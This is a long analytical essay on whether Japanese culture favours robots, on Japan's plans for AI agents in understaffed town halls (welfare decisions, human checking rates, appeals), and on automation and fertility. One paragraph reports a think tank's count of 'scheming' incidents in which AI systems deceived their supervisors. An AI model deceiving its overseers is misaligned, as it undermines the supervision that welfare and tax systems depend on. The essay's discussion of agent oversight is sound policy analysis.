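Kaplan's *Who is Afraid of the Humanoid?* (2004), which many later researchers have taken up, compared Western and Japanese attitudes to robots. According to the Goethe-Institut's *Why are humans scared of robots?*, Kaplan worked at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris. Sony was selling a robot dog called Aibo at the time.

*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) summarises his argument that Westerners use machines to explain human beings. They understood the heart as a pump, for instance, once they had invented the pump. But they also believe that humans are special, so each machine that does something only people could do before seems to make humans less special. Japanese culture, in his view, separates the natural from the artificial less strictly, so building a humanlike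 machine is a way to discover the laws behind human nature, and nobody needs to feel diminished by it.

Much of the cultural background is religious. In Shinto, Japan's oldest religion, spirits can live in mountains, trees and stones, so a spirit in a machine is not a strange idea. Buddhism denies that anyone has a permanent soul, so lacking one does not set a robot apart from a person. The Japanese robot pioneer Makoto Nishimura wrote in 1928 that "artificial humans created by the hand of man are thus nature's grandchildren". Judaism, Christianity and Islam, by contrast, forbid idols, and a believer may see a machine in human form as an attempt to take God's role.

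The Japanese engineer Masahiro Mori took the Buddhist argument furthest. In *The Buddha in the Robot*, he wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the capacity for enlightenment. Mori is better known for the "uncanny valley", the most famous theory of why people dislike certain robots. He proposed in 1970 that robots become more appealing as they grow more humanlike, until they are almost human and suddenly seem eerie.

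Fiction is the other main source. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which the machines revolt, and Hollywood has often repeated the plot. Japan's most famous robot is Astro Boy, the hero of a comic that Osamu Tezuka began in 1951. A scientist builds him to replace a dead son and then rejects him, but he finds a second mentor and fights crime. Japanese comics do have evil robots, but they seldom pit humanity against machines.

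People still make this argument, and some scholars have extended it to the rest of Asia. Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, argue that Western traditions place humans above everything else on Earth, which makes machines seem like outsiders and rivals, while Eastern traditions give people and things a shared place in nature. Few Japanese may hold these beliefs literally, but more than 80% take part in some Shinto practices, and old customs can shape behaviour after people forget the reasons for them. Yam and colleagues cite research in China, where people from rice-growing regions still tend to think differently from those in wheat-growing regions.

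The most plausible version of the claim requires only that Japanese people lack an inherited reason to feel threatened by robots, not that they think robots have souls. This could explain Japan's turn to robots only if Japanese people feel differently about them than people elsewhere do, and if that difference affects what firms, hospitals and households buy.

### What people say in surveys

Christoph Bartneck, then a robotics researcher in the Netherlands, tested the first of these points with the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, which a Japanese team had developed. Respondents rate 14 statements about interacting with robots, the influence of robots on society, and robots that have emotions. Ratings run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a higher score means a more negative attitude.

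Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005), in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, gave the scale to 53 people in Japan, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands. The Japanese were more worried than the others about what robots would do to society. But this was a small group, mostly of students, so two years later Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues reported on 467 people from seven countries. These were the average scores, leaving out Mexico, which had only 21 participants:

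| Country | Participants | Interacting with robots | Influence on society | Robots with emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 58 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |

Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese did not love robots and were worried about their effects, especially where emotions were involved. The scores support the first claim better than the second. Americans were the least negative about interacting with robots, but their lead over the Japanese was too small to rule out chance. The Japanese were clearly less negative about interaction than the Germans and the Chinese, and less negative than the Germans about robots' effects on society. They were the most negative about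 robots with emotions, but only the difference from the Germans was statistically significant, and barely so.

About half of the participants came from online groups for Aibo fans, and these fans liked robots more than other people did. Fans made up 60% of the Japanese sample but 38% of the German one, which may have made Japan look friendlier to robots than it is.

Later surveys haven't settled the matter. *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, by Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, found that British people felt more negative about humanoid robots than Japanese people did, but Bartneck's British and Japanese participants hardly differed. Kanya's 2024 Vienna thesis on social robots, *Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction*, did not confirm Japan's reputation as unusually robot-friendly.

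### What people associate with robots

Questionnaires about robots can be misleading in Japan because people there often hear that their country loves robots. A respondent without a firm opinion may simply repeat this, and others may keep their doubts to themselves. A questionnaire is an explicit measure because it asks people directly for their views, whereas an implicit measure tries to infer associations from behaviour that people can't easily control.

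MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, used both explicit and implicit measures with 479 academics at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University. The implicit measure was the implicit association test, in which participants press one of two keys as quickly as possible to sort silhouettes of robots and humans, mixed with pleasant and unpleasant words. In one round, humans share a key with pleasant words, and in another, robots do. People tend to be faster when they already associate the two things on a key.

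In simplified form, the score is

D = (H − R) / S

where H is the average response time when humans share a key with pleasant words, R is the average when robots do, and S is the standard deviation of the response times, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone takes 800 milliseconds in the first case and 920 in the second, and that S is 300. Then D is −0.4, and the minus sign means that this person finds it easier to link pleasant words with humans.

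Men in both countries scored −0.40. Comparing only the men is safer because just 5% or so of the Osaka respondents were women. By this measure, the Japanese academics had no more pleasant associations with robots than the Americans did. A second test replaced the words with pictures of weapons and harmless objects. Both groups linked weapons more with robots than with humans, and the link was somewhat stronger among the Americans.

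The questionnaire showed small differences in the expected direction. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), Japanese men averaged −1.76 and American men −2.23, so both groups clearly preferred people. Japanese men also felt slightly warmer towards robots, although they had much more experience with them, from reading about robots to building them.

An implicit score measures associations, which people pick up from films and news as well as from their own experience, so it doesn't reveal what somebody "really" believes. MacDorman and colleagues cite research on heavy drinkers whose associations with alcohol were negative in the standard test, perhaps because society disapproves of drinking, but positive in a version designed to capture personal feelings. Similarly, Americans may not be personally afraid of robots but may link them with weapons because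 the American military pays for so much robotics research. Neither measure can show whether someone would accept a robot at work or in a parent's nursing home.

The respondents may not have been thinking about the same machines. People who said they were not at all familiar with robots felt warmer towards them than people who were more familiar with them. MacDorman and colleagues suspect that the people unfamiliar with robots pictured characters from films, while the others pictured laboratory equipment.

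### Robots that look like people

The kind of robot may matter, so researchers should show people particular robots. For *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, Castelo and Sarvary (2022) ran online experiments in which they showed each participant a picture of a robot, described it as a companion and helper for the home, and asked how creepy or unnerving it would be to interact with it. They turned the answers into a comfort score from 0 to 10.

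Jibo looks hardly human, Kuri has a few human features, and Nadine has skin and hair and closely resembles the scientist who designed her. The second experiment also included a photograph of that scientist, described to some participants as a person and to others as a robot.

| Picture | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: Jibo | 7.24 | 6.15 |
| First experiment: Kuri | 7.20 | 6.22 |
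| First experiment: Nadine | 4.87 | 5.47 |
| Second experiment: Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| Second experiment: Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |
| Second experiment: scientist, described as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Second experiment: scientist, described as a person | 8.35 | 7.42 |

The Japanese were not more comfortable with robots in general. In the first experiment, the Americans were more comfortable with the two simpler machines. But human likeness reduced comfort less among the Japanese. In the second experiment, comfort was 3.4 points lower with Nadine than with Kuri among Americans and 1.8 points lower among Japanese. Castelo and Sarvary write in their summary that human likeness did not reduce Japanese comfort, which fits their first experiment but not their second.

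This is the best evidence for Kaplan's idea, since he was writing about humanoids. The Japanese participants also rated robots as slightly more lifelike, and people who saw robots that way were more comfortable with them. It's less clear that religion is responsible. The second experiment measured loneliness and familiarity with robots but not belief, and people may call a robot lifelike because they already feel at ease with it.

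### How engineers and officials built a robot culture

Some scholars doubt that Japan's affinity for robots is as old as those who cite it suggest. In *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, Šabanović (2014) argued that engineers, companies and the state have helped create it. She spent four months at a Japanese public research institute in 2005, interviewed 25 researchers at 16 other laboratories, and followed the field for years afterwards.

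She calls some of the links between robots and Japanese heritage "invented traditions", recent ideas that people present as ancient. A common example is the *karakuri*, a mechanical doll from the Edo period (1600–1867) that could serve tea or shoot arrows. Exhibitions present these dolls as ancestors of modern robots. But the dolls had become relatively obscure by the time people revived them in the 1960s, partly to answer the charge that Japan only copied foreign technology. In the 1930s, popular pictures in Japan showed robots as threatening machines from abroad.

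The state also helped promote robots to the public. METI wanted "partner robots" to become a growth industry. At the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, some 22 million visitors could see about a hundred robots cleaning, giving directions and looking after children, with *karakuri* dolls at the entrance to the robot pavilion. Organisers wrote special safety rules because accidents might put the public off. Officials would have had less reason to work so hard at persuading people if they had been sure that the Japanese naturally loved robots.

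Engineers used culture in a similar way. The robotic seal Paro comes with a birth certificate, styled like a Japanese family register, that names Nanto City as its birthplace. Its inventor compares it to the city's traditional crafts. Yet he did part of the development in Tsukuba and while visiting universities in the United States and Switzerland, and Paro's parts come from around the world.

Another team taught its humanoid HRP-2 a folk dance, officially to preserve the dance in case nobody was left to perform it. The team had spent six years trying and failing to find a commercial use for the robot, and one researcher described entertainment as a first step towards harder jobs. The engineers considered modelling the robot's appearance on Astro Boy, but his slim body had too little room for the parts, and they worried that people would object to making a boy work. They hired an artist from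 *Patlabor*, a cartoon series about robots that do municipal and industrial jobs. Culture clearly influenced how the robot looked, but it didn't provide a use for it.

Japanese researchers often cited Shinto to MacDorman's team as a reason the country accepts robots, but none admitted to believing that objects have spirits. Šabanović interviewed her subjects in English, and they knew she was comparing Japan with the United States, which may have encouraged them to talk about national character. But she found the same themes in their publications. One professor at Waseda University in Tokyo wanted to give Japanese robots a heart as well as a mind, and contrasted them with Western ideas of intelligence. American engineers, however, were already building robots with emotional responses, such as Kismet.

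The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson is more concerned with what the robots are for. In her view, as Šabanović reports it, new machines can embody traditional ideas about family and nation. Designers give humanoids conventional male and female roles, and robot helpers let politicians avoid changing who does the care work at home or who may settle in the country. Robertson calls such machines "retro-tech". One of Šabanović's interviewees said that newcomers of other nationalities make Japanese people nervous and that this was one reason for the success of robots.

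The Japanese care home where James Wright did his fieldwork gave up on all three of its robots, so an image of harmony between people and robots is a poor guide to how robots are used day to day.

Another objection is that foreigners who repeat the story may be engaging in techno-orientalism, which means treating Japan as exotically technological, a place that shows everyone the future but remains strange. David Morley and Kevin Robins discussed the idea in 1995. It can lead people to imagine the Japanese themselves as robotic and to see ordinary business decisions as signs of a mysterious mentality. For example, reporters may look to Shinto to explain why a Japanese car maker buys robots, when they would explain an American car maker's purchase by its costs.

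The affinity claim could still be true despite this objection, because a stereotype can contain some truth. Japanese people use the stereotype too. Another Waseda professor, Atsuo Takanishi, told Šabanović that Japanese people process natural sounds in the left side of the brain, and connected this with their friendliness towards objects. Engineers seeking money and customers have good reason to say that their country is uniquely suited to robots.

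### South Korea, China and Germany as tests

South Korea and China both have a higher robot density than Japan, though Shinto and Astro Boy both come from Japan. A survey that Castelo and Sarvary review found that Japanese people were more likely than Koreans or Americans to assume that robots have autonomy and feelings, yet South Korea has automated its factories further than Japan has.

Supporters can reply that the cause is something all three countries share, such as Buddhism and Confucianism. One of the Waseda professors told Šabanović that Koreans and Chinese people, like the Japanese, find it easy to imagine a mind in a stone or a tree. But this reply gives up most of what was supposed to be special about Japan. It also fits poorly with Bartneck's survey, in which Chinese respondents were more negative about interacting with robots than Japanese, British or American respondents.

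Yam and colleagues point to favourable views of AI elsewhere in Asia. Korean doctors were generally positive about medical AI, and Chinese workers thought an algorithm assigned tasks more fairly than a human manager did. Neither example includes a Western group for comparison, so Western doctors and workers may feel the same.

East Asian countries also share rapid ageing and large car or electronics industries, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of religion. Germany is a useful comparison because it is a Western country with many robots. In Bartneck's survey, Germans were clearly more negative than Americans about interacting with robots, yet German industry has adopted them faster. Acemoglu and Restrepo linked this faster adoption partly to ageing.

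### What culture might still explain

Supporters of the affinity claim can reasonably reply that robot density counts industrial machines, and people don't need to feel at ease with a welding arm behind a fence. Culture should matter more for robots that talk to people or live with them.

Sales of Paro offer some support for a cultural explanation. By the time of Šabanović's article, about 2,000 of the robotic seals had been sold in Japan, 60% of them to private users, while buyers elsewhere were mostly institutions. Japanese households may well be more open to robot companions. Still, private users had bought only about 1,200 in a country of well over 100 million people. In Japanese nursing homes, where a friendly attitude toward robots should help most, conversation and companionship robots were far less common than monitoring sensors in 2017. Japan's own Cabinet Office also included no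 Japanese robots in its list of prominent humanoids.

Supporters also use familiarity to explain the disappointing surveys. Bartneck and colleagues suggested that the Japanese see more robots and so know their faults better. Yam and colleagues suggest the opposite effect, that exposure may be one reason Asians accept machines more readily. Both effects could exist, but a theory that can explain either result is hard to test. The difference in exposure may also have changed. The Osaka academics had far more experience of robots than their American colleagues, but in Castelo and Sarvary's second experiment the Japanese reported seeing robots in the media less often than the Americans did.

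MacDorman and colleagues looked mainly to institutions for an explanation. Large Japanese firms kept their staff for life and retrained them, so workers had less to fear from new machines. Nearly two thirds of Japanese bachelor's degrees were in science and engineering, compared with about a third in the United States. MacDorman and colleagues also reported a suggestion by the robotics researcher Sara Kiesler that once Japan had trained many robot engineers for its factories, they looked for new uses for their skills. That could explain why Japan built so many companion robots before many people wanted them.

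Culture may also play a part. Several robotics professors and students told MacDorman's team that comics had drawn them to the field, though some of their colleagues were sceptical. Stories about helpful robots may also help a ministry win support for a robot plan, and Castelo and Sarvary's results suggest that Japan could be a better market for very humanlike machines. These influences affect which robots a country builds and how it presents them. They can't explain when Japan turned to robots, because Shinto and Buddhism were already centuries old in 1950, when the country had no industrial robots.

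Japan's turn to robots may owe more to attitudes toward foreigners than to attitudes toward machines. MacDorman and colleagues listed the difficulty of bringing in foreign labour as one reason for Japan's use of robots, and planners at the time preferred care robots to large numbers of foreign care workers. Attitudes toward foreigners are also cultural, but they can change within a few years, unlike an ancient belief about spirits, and many other rich countries share them.

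## Who will run towns that cannot staff their own offices?

Most of the work in a Japanese town hall consists of receiving forms, checking them, making a decision and writing back, so attitudes to humanoid robots matter little there. Japan's 1,741 municipalities keep the register of residents, collect local taxes, allocate nursery places and decide who gets public assistance, the country's basic welfare benefit. Many are running short of staff. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) is now considering how much of the work AI could take over.

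### Half the staff by 2040

Many local officials belong to the large generation born in the early 1970s. They will retire around 2040, when there will be only about a third as many people in their early twenties as in that generation, according to the slides by 石川. Municipalities will have to compete with private employers for these young people.

Towns are shrinking as well. About 30% of municipalities had fewer than 10,000 residents in 2024, and the ministry expects the share to exceed 40% by 2050. A town that loses half its residents still has to hold elections, keep the register and inspect its bridges. Population decline also adds new tasks, such as dealing with empty houses and helping people whose last local shop has closed.

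In 2018 the ministry published a vision of local government in 2040. According to a 2024 report by officials in the city of Sagamihara, the vision was that municipalities should be able to carry out their essential functions with half their usual staff. This was a goal for redesigning town halls, not a prediction that exactly half the posts would be empty.

### What small towns want

In June 2026 the Japan Research Institute for Local Government published a survey of administrative workloads in small municipalities. Only 60 of the 290 municipalities contacted replied. The most overworked towns may have been the least likely to reply, and one respondent complained that the survey itself was a burden. The survey can't represent all small towns, but it does provide firsthand accounts of a staff shortage.

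Some towns hold joint recruitment exams or have dropped the specialist paper from their exams to attract more applicants. One works with its neighbours to find people who failed another town's exam and might still want a job. A respondent from a remote part of Iwate, in northern Japan, wrote that the more capable employees do far more of the work and tend to drop out. Another town said it relied on "each employee's effort and sacrifice" to cope with the plans and surveys that higher levels of government demand.

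Respondents had high hopes for digital tools, but they also said that digital work, like infrastructure, was a large burden relative to the importance they gave it. The institute suspects this reflects the move to standardised computer systems, which the national government ordered partly to make later automation easier.

Many towns also wanted the state to abolish, simplify or take over some of their tasks. One town now uses AI to write up its official plans after staff have settled the main points. This saves time, but dropping an unnecessary plan would save more.

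The shortage therefore depends partly on what the state requires of small towns and what they can offer workers. METI projects that Japan will have more clerical workers than it needs in 2040, many of them around Tokyo. Better pay or remote work might draw some of them to jobs in town halls elsewhere. Towns can also pool routine paperwork in one office, which the interior ministry encourages. A town hall post is a vacated role in the full sense only if such measures have failed to fill it.

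### What AI does in town halls now

By October 2025, 74% of Japan's local governments were using AI in some form, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Weighing AI Agents for Understaffed Local Govts* (2026). The figure matches a ministry survey of all 47 prefectures and 1,741 municipalities, which officials announced in *Publication of the Results of the FY2025 Survey* (2026). In that survey, 1,322 local governments used AI or robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed steps such as copying data from one system to another. The share is 71% without the 48 that used only robotic process automation.

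Every prefecture and all 20 of the large cities with special status had adopted generative AI by October 2025. The share of other municipalities that had adopted it rose from 30% to 46% in ten months. The most common uses, including trials, were drafting greeting speeches, summarising minutes and preparing answers to questions in the local assembly. There were also 416 reports of it being used to draft local rules.

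Local governments have reported savings from several kinds of AI:

| Where | Task | Reported result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saitama | Matching children to nursery places | About 1,500 staff hours cut to less than an hour of computing | In use |
| A city of 39,000 people | Transcribing meetings | 5,770 hours a year (57.7%) | In use |
| A city of 82,000 people | Automated calls about residents' tax | 12,700 hours a year | In use |
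| Chiba Prefecture and eight cities | Writing up welfare consultations | 22.1% less time per consultation | In use |
| Osaka | Filing and checking employees' commuting notices | Up to about 40% less time | Trial |

Officials in Saitama used to work through complicated rules by trial and error to place several thousand children. Developers turned those rules into a program that, unlike a chatbot, searches for the best allocation. Its result is the most dramatic in the table, but 1,500 hours is less than one full-time employee works in a year. The system probably helps most by removing the work from a few very busy weeks.

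Some of the other figures look like estimates. If 5,770 hours is 57.7% of the time once spent on transcripts, the earlier total was exactly 10,000 hours, which is suspiciously round. The city with the automated tax calls also used them to reach people its staff had never had time to ring, so some of the "saved" hours may be for work nobody did before. Osaka's 40% is only a possibility the city saw in a trial, and commuting notices are internal paperwork that doesn't affect residents.

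Savings across a whole office are smaller than these examples suggest. 長崎市 (2026), the city government of Nagasaki, gives all its employees access to generative AI and estimates that each saves about ten minutes a day. That is roughly 2% of a working day, or the work of two people in an office of 100. Under the 2018 vision, the same office would need to save the work of fifty. Tools that help with one task at a time seem unlikely to save that much, which is one reason the ministry is now interested in agents that could handle an entire procedure.

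### Two kinds of agent

On 9 July 2026 the ministry held the first meeting of a study group on AI in local government. The group includes law professors, a practising lawyer and officials from four municipalities. Local governments rarely use AI agents outside trials, so most of what the group discusses is still only planned.

In the main paper for that meeting, ministry officials divided agents into two types. One type, the workflow agent, follows steps that people have set in advance. For example, if an employee requests a business trip, one agent draws up the itinerary and calculates the cost, a second checks the request against the travel rules, and a third checks that the budget can cover it. If the last two find no problem, the system approves the trip. Staff can test each step separately and reuse it elsewhere, so the budget agent might later handle other kinds of request.

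An autonomous agent chooses its own steps. A resident could enter a new address, and the agent would work out which procedures the move requires, decide their order, operate the computer systems and report when it finished. For one family, this might involve the resident register, health insurance, child allowance and a school transfer, which different departments now handle. The ministry also imagines an agent that takes a policy area from an official, gathers data, compares options, revises its own plan and returns a proposal.

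The second type could save residents and staff much more trouble, but it is harder to control. Older systems restrict what a user can open or change, and rely on the user's judgement within those limits. An agent that is allowed to update addresses might still update the wrong ones, or it might collect files that an employee would have recognised as irrelevant. Very tight permissions would prevent this but also make the agent less useful. The ministry is therefore asking how to govern what an agent does as well as what it can access.

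Its paper cites a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which examined more than 180,000 records of AI use that people had posted on X. The think tank found 698 incidents related to "scheming", such as an AI system deceiving its supervisors, and a 4.9-fold increase over about six months. Public posts are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens, since people share strange behaviour more readily than ordinary behaviour and the number of users is growing. Still, the incidents show why an agent with access to tax and welfare records needs safeguards beyond a password.

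### One claim for public assistance, step by step

The ministry has chosen Hamamatsu for a trial on the resident register and Kobe for one on public assistance, both in the fiscal year to March 2027. Consultants and officials will first watch how staff do the work, then look for parts that AI could do and test prototypes. In July the ministry had not yet selected the AI supplier, so the table below describes ideas for the Kobe trial, most of them untested there.

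| Stage of a new claim | What AI or other software might do | What staff would do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Point out missing entries and documents on income and assets | Talk to the applicant and accept the claim |
| Registration | Copy the details into the welfare system | Correct mismatches |
| Investigation | Search for other benefits, query banks online, transcribe and summarise interviews, suggest further questions | Visit the home, contact relatives, order a medical examination if necessary |
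| Decision | Make a first assessment of whether the person qualifies | Confirm or change it |
| Notice | Draft the letter | Check and issue it |

The decision itself looks like simple arithmetic:

monthly benefit = minimum living cost − countable income

In an invented example, someone with a minimum living cost of 120,000 yen and an income of 70,000 yen would receive 50,000 yen. Ordinary software can do that subtraction without AI, but establishing the facts is harder. Staff have to judge, for example, whether the applicant is able to work and whether a brother who sometimes sends money can be expected to continue. They can get account balances from a bank query, but not the answer to either question.

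Caseworkers are also supposed to help people become independent, which takes time and some trust. If AI writes the visit record, a caseworker may be able to listen more and type less. Ibaraki Prefecture already uses generative AI in welfare consultations for this purpose. Tokyo and a public technology body, GovTech Tokyo, are developing a tool nicknamed Hogoro that finds the laws, notices and past cases relevant to a claim. With both tools, staff still make the decision.

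Registering a move requires less judgement. A new resident reports to the counter, and staff check the details and the person's identity, accept the notification, enter it in the system and inform the previous municipality. In the ministry's sketch, AI compares the resident's face with a photograph, makes the decision automatically and writes the notice of acceptance. The sketch doesn't list a step where staff confirm the decision, as it does for public assistance, long-term care insurance and child allowance.

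Hamamatsu's representative had doubts about parts of this plan, according to the minutes of the first meeting. The ministry wants AI to find gaps in the forms, but Hamamatsu has introduced counters where residents no longer fill in forms by hand, so gaps don't occur. The representative suggested that AI might be more useful for understanding accurately what a visitor wants and recording it. Identity checks also differ between municipalities, so a system that works in Hamamatsu may not work elsewhere.

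The trials are supposed to expand next year. According to the project outline, 総務省's *地方自治体におけるAIトランスフォーメーションに関する研究会（自治体AX研究会）* (2026), officials aim to extend them to more procedures and places and to have several municipalities adopt the results. The ministry's slides for the study group's second meeting, due in September 2026, include a request for 720 million yen in the next budget for trials of agents and of automating whole procedures in municipalities of different sizes. A third meeting, on agents, was planned for October. Jiji Press reported that an interim report is due by the end of March 2027 and a final one around that summer.

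### If staff check every case

At the first meeting, one participant pointed out that staff who have to check every case will not save enough labour. The reason is easy to see in a simple formula:

minutes saved per case = T − q × k

where T is the time a case takes without AI, q is the share of cases that staff check, and k is the time each check takes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim takes 60 minutes of desk work. If an AI system prepares it, a proper check still takes 40 minutes, because the caseworker has to read the same bank statements and visit notes. Checking every claim therefore saves only 20 minutes per claim, a third of the work. To save half, she could check no more than three claims in four. If she checked one in ten, she would save an average of 56 minutes per claim, but the AI system would in effect decide the other nine.

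If the AI system gets 2% of claims wrong, it makes 20 mistakes in every 1,000. A random check of one claim in ten would catch about two of them. The other 18 people would receive the wrong decision, and some might have no other income.

Staff could also make each check shorter. If the caseworker spent ten minutes reading the AI system's summary, she could look at every case and still save 50 minutes, but she would probably miss anything the summary left out. A member of an earlier ministry working group on AI warned that people who keep using AI output unchanged may become lazy, and asked whether a state could survive that. The remark sounds exaggerated, but the practical risk is serious, because an employee who has approved 500 correct assessments in a row may pay little attention to the next one.

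Staff could concentrate on checking the cases where mistakes do most harm. In the same example, if one claim in five ends in refusal and staff check only the refusals, they save 52 minutes per claim on average. A person would still read the file before anyone was refused a benefit. But wrongful approvals, which cost public money, would get through, as would awards that are too low, unless staff checked these as well. This seems a better compromise than random checks, at least for welfare.

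Kyoto Prefecture is testing a different way to choose cases. Three AI agents examine the same invoice separately, one as the department that ordered the goods, one as the accounts office and one as the auditors. A fourth agent sets out their findings side by side. Staff check less when the three agree, assuming an error is less likely, and concentrate on the points of difference when they disagree.

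The value of this method depends on whether the agents make different mistakes. If each misses 5% of false invoices and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss about one false invoice in 8,000. If they run on the same model and tend to miss the same ones, all three could miss as many as one in 20. Giving each agent a different role doesn't guarantee that it will notice different things. A trial to test this would need to include invoices with known errors.

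Another suggestion at the first meeting was that AI systems might audit one another, because people alone may become unable to supervise more advanced ones. The same objection applies. Somebody also has to decide what the auditing system should look for and what happens when it flags a problem.

### Reasons, responsibility and appeal

A public authority issues decisions on public assistance in its own name, even if nobody there has read the file. The ministry has not settled who is responsible when AI did most of the work on a decision, and its study group is supposed to consider this.

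Current rules partly answer this question. In fiscal 2023, a ministry panel took the view that an authority must still give reasons for its formal decisions, and that a public employee must be involved as long as AI can't give adequate ones. Employees should also be able to correct the AI system when a case raises considerations that earlier ones did not. Another ministry group has studied how public bodies use AI, and officials are now drafting guidelines on the legal limits.

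The panel's condition may become easier to meet than the panel intended. A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any result, including a wrong one, and the explanation may not match how it reached that result. Suppose an agent refuses a claim because it counted a one-off gift as monthly income, and then writes that the applicant's income exceeds the minimum. The applicant has been given a reason but can't use it to find the mistake. An adequate reason would have to list the sums the agent counted and the rule it applied.

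Decisions made by rule-based systems are easier to reproduce and explain. Saitama could in principle run its nursery program again with the same data and trace why one child got a place and another did not. A generative model may give a different answer the second time, and its supplier may have replaced it by the time anyone asks for an explanation. A participant at the first meeting therefore said that reproducing and explaining agents' decisions was a central problem. Under Tokyo's guidelines of March 2026, officials should keep AI output traceable as far as is technically possible and reasonable, and decide in advance which employees are responsible if something goes wrong.

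These records matter most when somebody appeals. Under Japan's Public Assistance Act, a refused applicant can ask the prefectural governor to review the decision, and must do so before going to court. The reviewer would need to know what information the AI system retrieved, what it recommended and whether the caseworker changed anything. A caseworker who only confirmed the recommendation might be unable to explain it.

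Appeals are also a weak substitute for checking. They work only if the people affected, who are often ill or short of money, notice a mistake and challenge it in time. Nobody appeals against an award that is too generous, and few will notice one that is slightly too low. A low number of appeals would therefore be poor evidence that the system works.

Privacy law may restrict agents sooner. Japanese public bodies can generally use personal information only for the purpose for which they hold it. An agent that handled everything involved in a house move would use information held for several different purposes. One participant suggested defining the purpose by events in a resident's life, such as moving house, instead of by administrative procedure. This would make a one-stop service possible, but it would also give a single system access to far more information about each person than most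 clerks have now.

### Who would supervise the agents?

Kobe is better prepared for these problems than most places. Its AI ordinance requires a risk assessment before certain uses, and the city's representative said that decisions affecting residents' rights need especially careful assessment. But the towns that most need agents are often the least able to supervise them. Of the municipalities with up to 50,000 residents, 189 have at most one employee responsible for digital matters.

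The obvious remedy is to share systems. In Tokyo, 53 municipalities already use a platform on which employees can build AI tools and share them with other offices. According to the interior ministry's reference slides, the Digital Agency plans a trial from about October 2026 to September 2027 in which municipalities can use generative AI to search some central government material instead of sending questions to ministries. The mayor of Ichinomiya, a city in central Japan, wants the ministries to develop common systems. He fears that otherwise each municipality will build its own and later have to replace it at great expense, as happened with their older software.

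A shared system would give a small town expertise it could never afford alone, but it would also give some influence over the town to whoever writes the system's instructions. If 300 towns use the same welfare agent, its instructions affect how all of them treat a borderline claim. Each town would still have an elected mayor, but perhaps no staff who could explain the agent's recommendations to her. Some uniformity would be welcome, since applicants with the same needs should not get different answers in neighbouring towns. It would do more harm where towns are supposed to differ, such as in deciding how to use an empty school.

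Ministry officials expect the organisation of town halls to change too. In a talk on 30 July 2026, 五月女, who heads the office in charge of this work, contrasted today's specialised departments, hierarchy and paperwork with a future of networks, shared knowledge and agents. He listed how best to organise and staff such a town hall as an open question.

In the institute's survey, small towns named closeness to residents and quick decisions as their main strengths. Automation could protect these if it gave employees more time to see residents. Kamikawa, a Hokkaido town with fewer than 10,000 residents, planned to reduce its counter staff from nine to four by fiscal 2026 and move the other five to planning and to work outside the office, according to 総務省's *地域DXの推進に係る取組について* (2024). If those five retire and the town can't replace them, the software will keep the counter open but won't free anyone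 for the other work.

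## Does automation push birth rates lower still?

Japanese town halls are turning to software because they can't find enough young staff. In this account, low birth rates lead to automation, but automation could also lower birth rates further. If it makes jobs for people in their twenties scarcer or less secure, some of them may never have the children they wanted. Twenty years later, employers would have even fewer recruits and more reason to automate.

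The Yale sociologist Emma Zang warns that automation in China may be eroding stable jobs for young workers and could entrench low fertility unless wages, access to housing and child care improve, according to Feedbagel's *China's AI automation push risks worsening youth job instability and fertility crisis*. But births might recover if machines left couples with more money and time, and the worker shortage that justified the machines would then slowly shrink.

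### Three generations at a rate of 0.8

South Korea's total fertility rate was 0.8 in 2025, far below the replacement level of 2.1. The effect on later generations is

births after n generations = births today × (F / 2.1)ⁿ

where F is the total fertility rate. At 0.8, each generation of births is about 0.38 times the last, so 100 births become 38, then 15, then 6. Works in Progress' *Why is South Korean fertility so low?* reaches the same result, that 100 South Koreans today would have six great-grandchildren between them.

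Korean mothers who gave birth in 2025 were 33.8 years old on average, so three generations take about a century. Annual births would fall from 254,300 in 2025 to roughly 97,000 around 2059, 37,000 around 2093 and 14,000 around 2126.

This calculation assumes that the rate stays at 0.8 for a hundred years and that nobody moves in or out. Small differences in the rate compound over that time. At a rate of 0.9, the third generation would have 8 births instead of 6, and at 1.5 it would have 36.

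Such a projection is not a forecast of extinction. Demographers can't predict the fertility rate for 2060, and they have trouble predicting it even two years ahead. South Korea's rate reached 0.80 in 2025, a year earlier than in the government's optimistic projection. Families that want several children also make up a growing share of later generations if their children want the same. And a population shrinks more slowly than its annual number of births, because most people alive today have decades left to live.

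### How machines could affect families

Economists have mostly studied how men's jobs affect marriage. In Gary Becker's theory, a couple gains from marrying partly because one partner can specialise in paid work and the other in the home. That gain shrinks when men's earnings fall towards women's. The sociologist William Julius Wilson put more weight on men's absolute earnings, and argued that the loss of blue-collar jobs left fewer men able to support a family. Under both theories, robots that take over men's factory work should lead to fewer marriages.

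Automation could also raise wages or shorten hours, which would make children easier to afford and look after. Adachi and colleagues found both higher wages and shorter hours in Japanese regions that gained robots. The effect of women's higher pay on births is harder to judge, because it gives a family more to spend but also means that time away from work costs more in lost wages.

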